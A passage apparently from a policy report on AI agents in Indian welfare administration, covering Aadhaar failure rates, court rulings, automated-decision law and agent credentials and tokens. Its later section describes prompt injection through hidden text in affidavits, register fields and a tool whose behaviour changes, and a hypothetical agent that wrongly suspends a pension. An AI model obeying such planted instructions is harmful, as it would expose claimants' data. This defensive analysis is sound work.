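| 0.232% | "Biometric accuracy", without a definition in the majority's passage on exclusion | Whether it counted attempts, people or the performance of the matching software |
| 6% | Fingerprint authentications across the country that failed, 36.9 million in all | How many people these were, and what they wanted |
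| 8.54% | Iris authentications that failed, 927,000 in all | The same |
| 12% | Authentications for government services that failed | People who needed several attempts in one day, whom UIDAI could count as successes |

The fingerprint and iris figures come from The Quint's *How Does Aadhaar Verdict Help the Excluded Millions?* They imply about 615 million fingerprint checks and 11 million iris checks, so the combined failure rate was also about 6%. The 12% failure rate comes from the 88% success rate that UIDAI's chief executive reported for government services. According to Biometric Update, his slide showed that the success rate for government services had fallen from 96.4% in 2013, while the rate for banks, telecom companies and other private services had improved.

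These figures could all be correct. Software that compares two clean prints may reject very few genuine ones, and the failure rate will rise once the dry fingers, dirty scanners and mistyped numbers of real shops come in. But a court deciding about food needs the rate from the shops. Applied to one collection on each of India's 205 million ration cards, a rate of 0.232% would mean about 476,000 failures a month, and 12% would mean 24.6 million. (Neither is an estimate of how many families went hungry, since some would have used a one-time code.)

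Sikri observed that some of the 0.232% must have failed while doing something other than claiming welfare. That is true, but it doesn't help his argument much, because UIDAI's own slide showed a higher failure rate for government services than for private ones.

The Quint made the opposite mistake when it counted Raeesa Begum, a 55-year-old its reporter met near Delhi, among "the 3.69 crore" (36.9 million) people whose thumbprints had failed. That figure counts attempts, so the number of people was smaller. Begum's family had received no ration that September, but according to the article itself, this was because her ration shop was shut. Its owner had fled after police opened a grain fraud case against him.

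The fraud is a better argument than Begum's case against relying on authentication figures, because each theft would have entered UIDAI's statistics as a successful check. A former employee of a district ration office said his superiors gave him their passwords and had him enter his own Aadhaar number beside other people's names. He then pressed his own thumb on the machine, which printed a receipt in the beneficiary's name.

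The majority relied on the 99.76% figure partly because the petitioners had not disputed it. An advocate who receives an accuracy figure for an agent should therefore challenge its definition before a judge relies on it. "98% of renewals processed correctly" could mean that officials agreed with the agent in 98% of cases, which is weak evidence of accuracy if they rarely checked the agent's decisions.

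### What the law promises when a check fails

Section 7 of the Aadhaar Act requires that a person without an Aadhaar number be offered "alternate and viable means of identification". Section 8, as Parliament amended it in 2019, covers people who have a number but cannot authenticate because of illness, injury, old age or a technical fault. The organisation requesting authentication must provide another way to identify them, as regulations specify.

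An agent can breach this duty without refusing anyone. The office has not done what Section 8 requires if the agent leaves a case pending after a failed face check, nobody offers the claimant an alternative, and the payment lapses.

Officials tend to write the details into notifications for single schemes. On 14 October 2026 the Ministry of Social Justice and Empowerment issued one for the PM CARES for Children scholarship, which supports schoolchildren who lost their parents to Covid-19. Beneficiaries must prove that they hold an Aadhaar number or undergo Aadhaar authentication. Jagran Josh's *PM CARES for Children Scholarship* (2026) reports that a child without a number must apply for one and can meanwhile use the enrolment receipt, proof of age and a document showing their relationship to a parent or guardian. Those aged 18 or over can use the receipt with a voter card, ration card, passport,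 driving licence or certain other documents.

According to The Indian Awaaz's *Govt makes Aadhaar mandatory for Children Scheme of PM CARES* (2026), if authentication fails, officials are to try another biometric or a one-time code "wherever feasible", and no child may lose the scholarship because of the failure. This is sensible, though for an orphan the document linking her to a new guardian may be the hardest to get. It also largely repeats what the 2018 majority said, that no child should be denied a benefit for lack of an Aadhaar number if other documents show who she is.

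A week later, the press reported nearly the same rule for another scholarship, as in Patrika's *Aadhaar Authentication Rules* (2026). The ministry's 14 October notification covers only one scholarship, but Patrika had earlier presented it as relief for everyone whose ration or pension stops because a fingerprint fails. An assistant that learned the law from that earlier story would tell a pensioner that the notification protects her, when she should rely on Section 8 and her own scheme's rules.

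Delhi has gone further with its Unified Citizen Data Platform, where authentication is voluntary, people may use a voter card or driving licence instead, and the IT department must tell them about the alternatives, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi government allows voter ID, driving licence for citizen services* (2026). This duty matters most when an AI agent handles the conversation, because a claimant may never learn of an option the agent doesn't mention.

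### Pragya Prasun and the right to digital access

In 2023 a bank refused to open an account for Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, because she could not blink for its camera. The bank used blinking as a "liveness" test, to check that a person and not a photograph was in front of the camera. She and other survivors petitioned the Supreme Court, which heard their case together with a petition from Amar Jain, who is blind.

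Justices J. B. Pardiwala and R. Mahadevan of India's Supreme Court ruled for the petitioners on 30 April 2025. They held that Article 21 of the constitution, which protects life and personal liberty, includes a right to digital access because people increasingly reach essential services through digital platforms. The state must therefore design systems that disabled people can use. Verdictum's *Supreme Court Issues Directions For Making Process Of Digital KYC Accessible* reports that the judges also named rural and older people, the poor and linguistic minorities as groups that the digital divide excludes.

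*Access Denied?* (Simte, 2025) counts twenty directions from the court. Departments must appoint an officer responsible for digital accessibility. Regulated companies must commission regular accessibility audits from certified professionals and include blind people when they test a new app or feature. India's central bank must tell banks to accept ways of showing liveness other than blinking, and telecom customers must be able to use a paper process. Another direction, which bears closely on agents, requires that a designated officer be able to review the case and override the result when an accessibility problem has led to an automated KYC rejection.

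How far the ruling helps someone with worn fingertips is debatable. Simte points out that the judges did not directly address labourers' fingerprints or irises that have changed with age, though he thinks their reasoning leaves room for such claims. A lawyer for someone with worn fingertips could argue that Article 21 protects everyone and that the judges mentioned the rural poor. The government could answer that the court's twenty directions rest on the 2016 disability statute and concern KYC at banks and phone companies. The lawyer's argument seems stronger on the right itself, but the government's seems stronger on whether the directions already bind a ration shop.

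The Department of Telecommunications issued a circular, *Implementation of Hon'ble Supreme Court Judgment dated 30.04.2025* (2025), within two weeks of the judgment. It told operators to follow the judgment and linked to it, but set no standards or deadlines. A department that buys an agent could do better by writing the court's directions into the contract, so that a voice agent, for instance, must also work for deaf claimants.

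### Koili Devi and the West Bengal ration cases

The Supreme Court has been slower to rule on what happens when an office removes families from a list. Koili Devi, whose daughter Santoshi died in Jharkhand in 2017 after officials cancelled the family's ration card, filed her petition in 2019, according to Scroll's *‘Too serious’*. She asked for compensation, the restoration of cancelled cards and an independent inquiry into starvation deaths (Rajagopal, 2021).

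At a hearing in March 2021, Chief Justice S. A. Bobde first suggested that she should have gone to a High Court and was asking for too many things at once. Her lawyer, Colin Gonsalves, persisted. The judges then said the matter was too serious to treat as an ordinary dispute between two sides and that they would list it for final hearing, according to The Week (2021). They also asked the central government to respond. No final ruling appears to have followed.

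Gonsalves told the judges that the court had already forbidden officials to insist on Aadhaar for statutory entitlements. That overstates the law, because the 2018 majority let governments require it. His argument is stronger if the complaint is that officials cancelled cards when they should have offered another way to identify the family. Until the court decides, nobody can treat the long delay as approval of bulk cancellation.

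After the voter roll in West Bengal was revised, the state government decided to verify and delete ration beneficiaries who were no longer on it. A petitioner warned in June 2026 that, by his estimate, 3.5 to 6 million ration cards could become inactive if officials applied the link between the roll and rations "mechanically" (Roy, *Plea claims people not getting rations after West Bengal SIR exclusion*). The Supreme Court sent him to the Calcutta High Court. On 1 July that court declined to grant interim relief in a public interest case, saying that no aggrieved person had objected (Das, 2026, *Denial Of Ration Benefits Due To SIR Deletion*).

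Two weeks later, the Supreme Court remarked orally that people removed from the electoral roll remain entitled to certain benefits, but again told the petitioner to go to the High Court (Jain, 2026, *'Though Removed From Electoral Roll, You're Entitled To Certain Benefits'*). An oral remark does not have the force of a written order, and in November another petitioner was still asking for one. He told the judges that a "one line clarification" would go a long way (Jain, 2026, *Petitioner Urges Supreme Court To Clarify SIR Deletion Won't Lead To Denial*).

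One written sentence saying that removal from the voter roll does not end a family's food ration would give officials a rule they could build into any software. Without it, each family may have to bring its own case, and families who have lost their rations are poorly placed to do so.

### A hearing before the money stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York City violated welfare recipients' constitutional right to due process by ending their benefits before they could appear in person at a hearing. Beforehand, the city gave them only seven days' notice and a chance to reply in writing. Someone who lives on welfare and loses it by mistake may go hungry while contesting the decision, which makes it harder to contest.

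The judges required the earlier hearing to include timely notice with reasons and a chance for the claimant to speak, question adverse witnesses, and bring a lawyer if she can find one. An impartial person must base the decision on the evidence presented and state the reasons. The hearing can be short and informal, but the judges objected to relying on written replies alone because many claimants could not write well. An agent that accepts only typed answers would have the same problem.

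Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the same court allowed the government to end disability benefits before a full hearing. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. It thought disability claimants were usually less desperate than welfare claimants and that medical reports were fairly reliable evidence.

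An agent changes this calculation in both directions. If it makes fewer errors than clerks, the government can argue that a prior hearing adds little. But an agent can also telephone every claimant, explain the evidence in their language and book a meeting at little cost, which weakens the argument that hearings cost too much. A hearing also matters more when the evidence is a name matched across two registers, which is far less reliable than a doctor's report.

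India's version of this principle is found in the rules of natural justice, under which an authority should normally hear a person before deciding against them. In *State Bank of India v. Rajesh Agarwal* (2023), the Supreme Court applied these rules to banks that label a borrower's account as fraudulent. If a company director is entitled to a hearing before that happens, it would be odd to deny a widow one before she loses her pension. India's drive against "inactive" ration cards looks vulnerable to this argument because it stops the grain first and verifies afterwards.

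### Rulings on whole identity and profiling systems

Other courts have considered whether the state should have launched a system at all. In 2019, Kenya's government began registering people for the Huduma Namba, a single identity number. The Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority whose members often struggle to get identity papers, challenged it. In January 2020, the High Court barred the government from collecting DNA and GPS coordinates and allowed the rest to proceed only under comprehensive regulations.

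Kenya's government then started to issue cards. In October 2021 Justice Jairus Ngaah quashed the decision to issue them because officials had not first carried out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people whose data a system will use. The country's data protection act requires one for high-risk processing. The government pointed out that it had collected the data before the act came into force, but he applied the act anyway. A ministry that tries an agent on live records before writing the assessment runs the risk that a court will quash its decision too.

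In April 2019, Jamaica's Supreme Court struck down an entire identity statute in *Julian Robinson v. Attorney General*. The law would have required everyone to enrol and give biometrics, and made it a crime to refuse. Chief Justice Bryan Sykes drew heavily on Justice Chandrachud's dissent in India's Aadhaar case. The court also found that the law treated citizens unequally, because they would have needed the new number to deal with public bodies while foreigners could use other documents. Parliament passed a voluntary scheme in 2021.

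The equality point applies even where using an agent is optional. If claimants who talk to the agent get an answer in a day and those who go to the counter wait two months, an old woman without a phone has a weaker right in practice than a neighbour who has one.

The Dutch system SyRI is the closest of these to an AI agent acting for the state. It combined data from several government bodies on matters such as work, benefits, debts and housing, and flagged people for possible fraud investigations. The authorities used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the state would not disclose the risk model or the indicators it used, so neither the people affected nor the judges could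 check whether the system was sound or discriminated against anyone.

An official had to investigate a SyRI flag before a benefit could be stopped, and the state relied on this in court. The Hague court still found that a flag significantly affected a person's private life, so an agency cannot assume that an agent is harmless because it "only recommends". The court also objected to the secrecy of SyRI's risk model, and would probably have objected to Telangana's refusal to release the code of Samagra Vedika.

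### Statutes on automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Ending a pension has such an effect. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A benefit office would normally need the last of these.

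Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a decision can still fall under it if a human approves whatever the software proposes. European data protection authorities have said that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. The EU's Court of Justice went further in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, in which a bank had refused a loan using a score calculated by a German credit agency. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, an agent that recommends suspension would be making the decision if officials nearly always follow its recommendations.

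Article 22 may change, since the European Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025. The UK has already relaxed its version. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automated decisions as long as people are told about them and can obtain human intervention, but sets tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

The EU's AI Act lists as high-risk the AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Act requires risk management, suitable data, automatic logs and effective human oversight for these systems. The public body must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using one, and a person affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

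A system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can be exempt from the high-risk class, unless it profiles people. Reading a claimant's tax, vehicle and electricity records to judge whether she is poor enough to qualify would almost certainly count as profiling. A chatbot that explains the rules would probably not be high-risk. Nor would a face check that only confirms a person's claimed identity, because the Act excludes such verification from its high-risk biometric uses. In Savitri's case, European law would classify the agent as high-risk, but not the face check whose failure misled it.

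None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Benefit systems fall under the earlier date. Until then, EU claimants have to rely on the GDPR, national administrative law and the reasoning in SyRI.

India has no equivalent of Article 22, and its Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 makes it easier to use data for welfare. Section 7 of that act (a different Section 7 from the one in the Aadhaar Act) lets the state process personal data to provide a subsidy, benefit or certificate without asking for fresh consent. This applies if the person consented to such use before or if the data is in a government register that the central government has notified.

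The rules that the government issued in November 2025 require officials to use only the data they need, protect it, and make reasonable efforts to keep it complete, accurate and consistent. Officials must also tell people whom to contact and how to exercise their rights. These requirements are scheduled to take effect in May 2027.

The exemption may or may not cover ending a benefit, since the section refers to providing or issuing one. A government lawyer would argue that checking who no longer qualifies is part of running a subsidy. A claimant's lawyer would argue that Parliament excused the state from asking for consent so that it could help people, and that a fraud search needs another legal basis. No court seems to have decided this.

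Applying these requirements to the harmful agent in Savitri's hypothetical renewal is a useful way to test how they work together, though only the Indian requirements would bind her pension office.

| Question | Source | How the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Did the office offer another way to prove identity? | Aadhaar Act, Section 8 | It asked only for a second face check and a reply to a text |
| Could she use what it offered? | *Pragya Prasun* | Her grandson had the phone, in another state |
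| Could she answer before the money stopped? | Natural justice; *Goldberg* | She found out at the bank |
| Was the data accurate enough to act on? | India's data protection rules, once in force | It confused her with a dead woman |
| Did anyone assess the risks before launch? | Kenya's 2021 ruling | The office would have to produce the document |
| Could she and a judge check the match? | SyRI | Only if the agent had saved the records it compared |

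### Who decides, and with what reasons

Even an agent that did well on all of these would raise unsettled legal questions, including whether its output is a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a letter in the tax office's name saying that it would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He borrowed the money and paid, but the office then told him he still owed interest. An official had typed some details into a template and had not checked the letter that the computer produced.

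Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires somebody to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. Nobody had concluded that the interest should be waived, so the letter was not binding. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought it would undermine administrative law if an authority could issue something that looked exactly like a decision and later disown it, particularly as machines do more of this work.

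The majority's test could hurt or help a claimant. If an agent grants Savitri's renewal by letter, the pension office might later say that no decision was made and ask for the money back. But if an agent suspends her pension without any official having reached a conclusion, she could argue that the suspension has no legal force and the payments must continue. In the worst case, a tribunal would refuse her appeal because there is no decision to appeal against, while her payments remain stopped.

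Legislatures can fix part of this. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make the minister's decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation, and Australian social security law treats a program's decision as the department's own. Both provisions date from a time when programs followed fixed rules and the responsible officer could in principle know what a program would do. India's Information Technology Act attributes an electronic message to the person whose automatic system sent it. That would show that the letter came from the pension office, but perhaps not that the office had lawfully decided anything.

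When a statute gives a named official discretion, such as a power to continue payments "in cases of hardship", courts generally expect that official to exercise it. Indian courts let the official delegate it only if the statute says so or clearly implies it. British law, under the 1943 case *Carltona*, lets civil servants act for their minister, partly because the minister answers to Parliament for them. Nobody knows whether judges would allow such delegation to software, which cannot be disciplined and whose supplier may change the model overnight.

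Germany's general law on administrative procedure permits a fully automated decision only if a statute allows it and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement. Under that rule, an agent could calculate a fixed pension from a date of birth, but could not decide whether a widow's explanation for a missed deadline is convincing. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that an algorithm may not be the sole basis of an individual administrative decision if it can revise its own rules without the responsible official's control and approval.

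A cautious Indian department could adopt the German approach without waiting for a court. It would have to check every clause of its scheme, because words such as "satisfied", "reasonable" and "sufficient cause" appear even in clauses that look purely mechanical. An agent could still collect the evidence on these points for an official. The official must be free to depart from the usual answer, since an authority with discretion may follow a policy but has to listen to someone who presents an unusual case.

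Courts have also required reasons for decisions. India's Supreme Court held in *Kranti Associates v. Masood Ahmed Khan* (2010) that an authority must record reasons for a decision that harms someone, even an administrative one. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a US federal court ruled against Idaho for cutting disabled people's care budgets with a formula that participants could not meaningfully challenge. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how their data led to the result, and that a complex mathematical formula is not enough.

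A language model will readily give an intelligible account of its decision, but the account may not be true. If someone asks the agent a month later why it suspended Savitri, it can write a fluent paragraph about a death record without reliable access to what produced its output at the time. A clerk may also invent a better reason afterwards, but a judge can question them about it.

It is safer to treat the agent's explanation as a draft and give reasons that people can check without it. A notice to Savitri could state the rule, identify the two records the office compared, show which details match and which differ, and name the officer who accepted that both records describe one person. She could then point out that the dead woman had a different father.

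## Giving the agent an identity and limited authority

A suspension notice can name the responsible officer only if the office's logs separate what the officer did from what the agent did. The quickest way to connect an agent to a register is to give it an employee's login, but then every log entry carries the employee's name. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used standards for logging in to online services, reports in its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) that insurance companies already have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. In Jharkhand, an agent with an officer's login and one-time codes would also defeat the safeguard that ties each ration card decision to a particular post.

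The remedy is to give the agent its own identity and a narrow, temporary permission for each task. A register can then check which agent is making a request, whom it represents, and whether it has permission. These checks don't confirm that the agent has identified the right person.

### Credentials, tokens and signed records

An agent credential is a digital certificate that links an agent to the person or office responsible for it. The agent signs its requests with a secret key, and the register checks each signature against the matching public key. The credential can also list what the agent cannot do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, imagine a doctor whose text-only agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary login details. The agent cannot process a specialist's video assessment, nobody notices its standard caveat, and the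 doctor receives a diagnosis that leaves out the video. If the agent had used a credential listing this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video. A pension agent that cannot read handwritten Hindi needs a credential that says so.

A token is a temporary digital pass that the agent presents with a request. South and colleagues propose a scheme with one token for the user, one for the agent, and a delegation token that connects them. The user signs the delegation token, which sets out what the agent may do, when the permission ends, and where a service can check whether she has withdrawn it. The scheme extends OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets, for example, a calendar app read someone's airline bookings without their airline password, and OpenID Connect, which adds information about who the person is.

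A scoped token covers only listed actions or records. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks ("renew this pension") from limits on resources ("read this one entry in the pension register"). Ordinary software can enforce a limit on resources exactly, because an entry is either on the list or not. Limits in plain language are easier to write, but a model may interpret "sensitive data" differently from the person who wrote it, so South and colleagues advise against relying on these limits alone. They suggest having a model translate plain-language instructions into formal rules for the user to approve. This might work for a pension officer with a technical colleague, but few pensioners could check the formal rules.

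The OpenID Foundation recommends that most agents' tokens expire within minutes, but its members have seen agents using tokens that last four months. At one change per second, a faulty agent could alter 600 records in ten minutes and more than ten million in four months. A renewal may take weeks, so an office needs two time limits. The officer's authorisation can run until the renewal deadline, while the agent requests a new ten-minute token each time it needs to act. The token should also include its purpose, so the register can reject requests from an agent that tries to use a renewal token to look for fraud.

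Tokens can be stolen, which is another reason to keep their time limits short. As NIST's *Back to the Future* explains, anyone who obtains an ordinary token can use it, and offices often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Newer protocols reduce this risk by making the sender prove that it also holds the right secret key.

Revocation means withdrawing a permission before it expires. If the pension register checks on every request whether the permission is still valid, revocation takes effect at the agent's next request. If the register checks only the expiry time, the agent keeps its access until the permission expires. Revocation does not restore a payment that the agent has already stopped.

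Each request should leave a signed record of the agent, the office it acted for, the purpose, the entry it opened and the register's response. The signature lets an auditor detect later edits. The register should keep its own copy, because an agent or its supplier could omit an embarrassing action from their copy.

### SETU's policy check on every request

The most detailed Indian proposal along these lines is the Semantic Electronic Trust Utility (SETU), which IIT Madras published in January 2026 with C-DAC, a government computing research centre. SETU is meant to spare Indians from repeatedly sending the same documents to different offices. A person would instead send proof of a single fact, such as being eligible for a certain benefit, and the underlying file would stay in the register that issued it. The person would keep these proofs in a digital wallet. A shared ledger would hold codes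 for checking that nobody had altered the proofs, but no personal data.

Agents would act on these proofs through a protocol called Bharat MCP. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting AI models to tools and data.) Bharat MCP has three layers:

- **Signed exchange.** The two sides verify each other's identity and exchange signed proofs instead of raw data.
- **Policy check.** The system intercepts every request and every use of a tool, and compares it with machine-readable rules, including rules drawn from India's data protection act. If an agent needs to know only whether an income is below the limit, the check should stop it from collecting the whole tax return.
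- **Agent governance.** The system registers each agent, scores how far to trust it and sets its permissions accordingly. Agents with low scores may only read, while those with higher scores may also change records and carry out tasks.

A citizen could authorise a verified agent to apply, renew or claim on her behalf for one purpose and a limited period. All permissions would be temporary by default. A regulator or court could order the network to suspend an agent, and the agent's operator could appeal.

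The policy check is the strongest part of the design because it sits outside the agent, so an agent that misreads its instructions still cannot get past it. Grading agents by trust is less convincing, since the possible harm depends at least as much on the action as on the agent. Even an excellent agent shouldn't be able to mark someone as dead. A department could account for both by setting a minimum trust score for most actions and barring all agents from a few.

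SETU's eligibility proofs would be only as accurate as the registers behind them. Live status checks would keep the proofs up to date, so people wouldn't have to send the same certificate again. But when a clerk wrongly records someone like Surjan Singh as dead, his proof could become invalid at every office at once. The plans include a status for disputed records, which could protect him if the scheme's rules required payments to continue during a dispute. SETU is a concept, and IIT Madras recommends limited pilots before expansion. Those pilots should count how often the policy check refuses legitimate requests, as well as how often it stops bad ones.

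### China's split between the person and the agent

SETU would make agents traceable to a responsible party. China has built a national system that does this while hiding the identity of the person behind an agent from the services it contacts. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system before its public release. The researchers built it and expected a public launch in the third quarter of 2026. The lead author heads a company with a stake in the venture that runs the system.

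A person first passes a face check with the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry then gives the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number in place of the person's name. The center links that number to the public key of each agent the person registers, and issues a credential confirming that a verified person stands behind the agent. Knowledge of who that is remains split:

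| Who | What they hold |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and the person's identity, but not the agent |
| State Information Center | The reference number and the agent, but not the person's identity |
| A service that the agent contacts | The agent's public address and proof that a verified person stands behind it |
| A legal authority that compels both bodies | The person's identity and the agent |

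An agent presents a fresh proof each time it calls a service that requires accountability, and the service keeps a record of the proof. To trace a harmful action, a legal authority would take the agent's address to the center, obtain the reference number, and then compel the ministry to reveal the name.

This protects people well against companies, because a shop or platform holds nothing that reveals its customer's legal identity. Someone who steals one agency's data gets only half the link. He and colleagues acknowledge that the design offers little protection from a government that can compel both agencies to combine their halves and trace a person. Law and procedure restrain such tracing, but no technical barrier prevents it. Each agency can keep its own log, but no oversight body can currently combine the two, and the system does not notify the person traced. They concede that splitting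 a cryptographic key among several parties would resist abuse better, but it would have meant re-engineering the national identity service.

The anonymity is also imperfect. Services can track an agent from one to another by comparing their records, and an agent that books appointments for only one household may reveal which household it serves. The State Information Center can group all of a person's agents under one number and cut them all off at the authorities' request. The appeal process remains unsettled, according to He and colleagues. If an Indian pensioner relied on agents for her food ration, pension and medical appointments, such an order would take away all her digital help at once.

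In welfare, hiding a claimant's identity is useful mainly before she makes a claim. Savitri's assistant could ask whether money from her son would affect her pension without revealing who she is, but the office must know her identity to pay her. State-side agents should not be anonymous. If a woman's pension stops, the notice should name the office whose agent was involved, so that she doesn't have to ask a court to trace it. If someone in Savitri's position failed China's face check, she could not register the agent that might have helped her deal with such a failure.

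### What existing standards can do

Much of the technology needed to identify an agent and limit its authority within a single department already exists. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, concludes that current versions of OAuth work well when one organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. They work less well across organisations, for tasks that continue while the user is away, and for agents that serve several people at once. No widely used protocol supports a shared agent, which is a serious gap for a family that uses one assistant on one phone.

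Authority is harder to trace when one agent passes a request to another. Suppose Savitri's assistant asks an agent at the village service centre to submit a correction, and that agent contacts the pension office. The office may see only that the request came from the service centre's agent. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, no standard ready for everyday use lets every system along such a chain trace the authority back to the person who gave it. The OpenID Foundation recommends narrowing permissions at every step. Savitri's assistant might be allowed to read her record, draft a correction and submit it, but it should pass on only the permission to submit that one draft.

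American work on a common approach to agent identity and authority is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible project for the US standards institute NIST to apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. But in November 2026 NIST was still inviting comments on the project's scope, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the current US administration's term for AI.) CoSAI, a coalition of technology companies and researchers, is developing its own open standard for delegation. A 2026 draft at the internet standards body IETF warns that too many groups are inventing incompatible methods in isolation.

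An Indian department therefore can't rely on the phrase "complies with the standard for agent delegation" in a contract. It can still require separate credentials, short-lived tokens and signed records, all of which existing standards support. It can also avoid long delegation chains by having its agent contact each register directly.

Agents that claimants bring themselves are harder to control, because the office doesn't issue their credentials. If Savitri gives an assistant her password, the office may not be able to tell the assistant from her. NIST argues that the secure route for consumers must also be the easy one, or people will keep sharing passwords. A pension office might offer a button marked "let someone help me" that issues a limited token, and provide the same option at the counter.

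### Savitri's renewal, one request at a time

In the invented renewal, the district pension officer authorises the office's agent to prepare all renewals due in March. When the agent reaches Savitri's case, it presents its credential to the department's token server, the program that issues permissions. The server confirms that her renewal is due and that the officer's authorisation is still valid. It then issues a token, valid for ten minutes, that identifies the agent, the officer's post, the purpose and Savitri's case.

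| The agent's request | What the token allows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open Savitri's pension entry | Reading that one entry | Allowed |
| Read her face check result and the name in her Aadhaar record | Reading both for this case | Allowed |
| Search the death register for anyone called Sabitri Devi | Looking up a death only by Aadhaar number | Refused |
| Draft a new spelling for the pension register | One draft, which an officer must approve | Allowed |
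| Ask a village official to visit her | One request for a visit | Allowed |
| Suspend the pension | Nothing, because the office gives no agent this power | Refused |

In the harmful version of this story, the agent went wrong when it searched for and found a dead woman with a similar name. Here it cannot make that search. If it tried to change Savitri's Aadhaar record or the shared record of deaths, those systems would also reject the request, because the token doesn't cover them. The token expires after ten minutes, so the agent must request another when the village official reports back a week later. The server will reject that request if the officer has since withdrawn the authorisation.

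Savitri's own assistant would need a different token, from her. That token might let the assistant read the reason for the failed renewal, draft a correction and submit it once within 60 days. If the assistant tried to change the bank account that receives her pension, the office would refuse and contact her.

The OpenID Foundation advises that systems "fail closed", meaning that they refuse any request whose credentials they cannot verify. This is sound advice for protecting the register, but a benefit office has to apply it with care. If the token server breaks down on 31 March and the agent can't file Savitri's renewal, the department should refuse the agent access to the register but keep paying her pension.

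### Authorised mistakes

Suppose the department had let the agent search the death register by name, because clerks have always done so. The agent confuses the two women and recommends suspending Savitri's pension, and an officer agrees. The agent's credential is genuine, and its token and every signature are valid. The records would help an auditor find out what happened, but the department would have to test the agent to learn how often it makes this mistake.

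Valid technical permission may also lack a legal basis. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not whether someone validly granted that authority or who is legally responsible. For example, a token server will issue tokens in a clerk's name even if the law gives the clerk no power to delegate. The paper proposes that states build a new registry linking each agent to a responsible person and to machine-readable legal terms. A pension office can start more simply by refusing to set up any permission until a lawyer has identified the statutory section or order that allows it, and then including that reference in the token.

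A policy check enforces only what its rules express, so it can easily enforce "No agent may suspend a pension" but not "show consideration in cases of hardship". The check also depends on what the agent declares. An agent that gives "renewal" as its purpose may be looking for reasons to end the pension, and its requests could look much like those for a real renewal. IIT Madras wants SETU's check to judge whether the intent behind a request is legitimate. Fixed rules can hardly do that. A language model might, but then the check could make the same kinds of mistakes as the agent.

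More seriously, a policy check can only block actions, so it can't prevent an agent from leaving Savitri's case pending until her payments stop. The department therefore needs a separate rule requiring the system to alert an officer and continue payments when a renewal is still open near its deadline.

### Instructions planted in documents

Someone may also deliberately mislead the agent through prompt injection, for example by hiding an instruction in an affidavit. Developers train models to treat instructions and documents differently, but nothing in how a model processes text guarantees that it will. If a middleman prepared the affidavit, the claimant may not know about the hidden instruction.

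The text can also be in a register's address field, where it could affect every agent that later opens the entry. Agents also read descriptions of their tools, which outside suppliers may write. The OpenID Foundation describes a demonstration in which researchers offered an agent a harmless-looking tool that supplied a random fact of the day. The tool later changed its behaviour, and could make the agent reveal data or misuse other tools it trusted. A department should therefore approve each tool in advance and check it again whenever the supplier changes it.

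Better models and filters can make such attacks less likely to succeed, but a department should plan for some to get through. South and colleagues therefore argue that permissions should rest on fixed limits on access to resources, which still hold when someone has tricked the model. If the agent has one token for all 20,000 renewals due in a district, a sentence planted in one affidavit could put every record at risk. A separate token for each case would limit the agent to that claimant's record. The agent should also start each case without any memory of the last one, so that the planted sentence doesn't carry over to the next claimant.

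An agent with narrow permissions can still do harm within them. The planted text could lead the agent to recommend a false claim or to put Savitri's bank details into a permitted message. The office can reduce these risks by letting the agent send messages only to contact details already on file and by showing the officer the original documents alongside the recommendation. A misled agent might also ask the claimant for a password or one-time code. NIST warns that agents can use requests for more information to obtain such credentials and then impersonate the user. It would be safer if the office told claimants to enter codes only on a separate screen that the agent can't read.

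### Fingerprints, shared phones and paid helpers

All of these designs assume that the person who authorises an agent is the person it will act for, which is often hard to establish in Indian welfare. Savitri could change a password after sharing it with her granddaughter, but she can't change her fingerprint. An agent that stored a copy of it could use it long after she withdrew her permission, and the register would record her as present each time.

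A safer method keeps the fingerprint on the person's own device. Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems*, recommend letting people unlock a phone with a finger or face. The phone then sends the service a digital key that the issuer can cancel. Savitri would unlock her phone with her finger, and the phone would sign the delegation token. This works well for someone with her own recent phone, but everyone else needs a counter at the office where an official can record the delegation and later cancel it.

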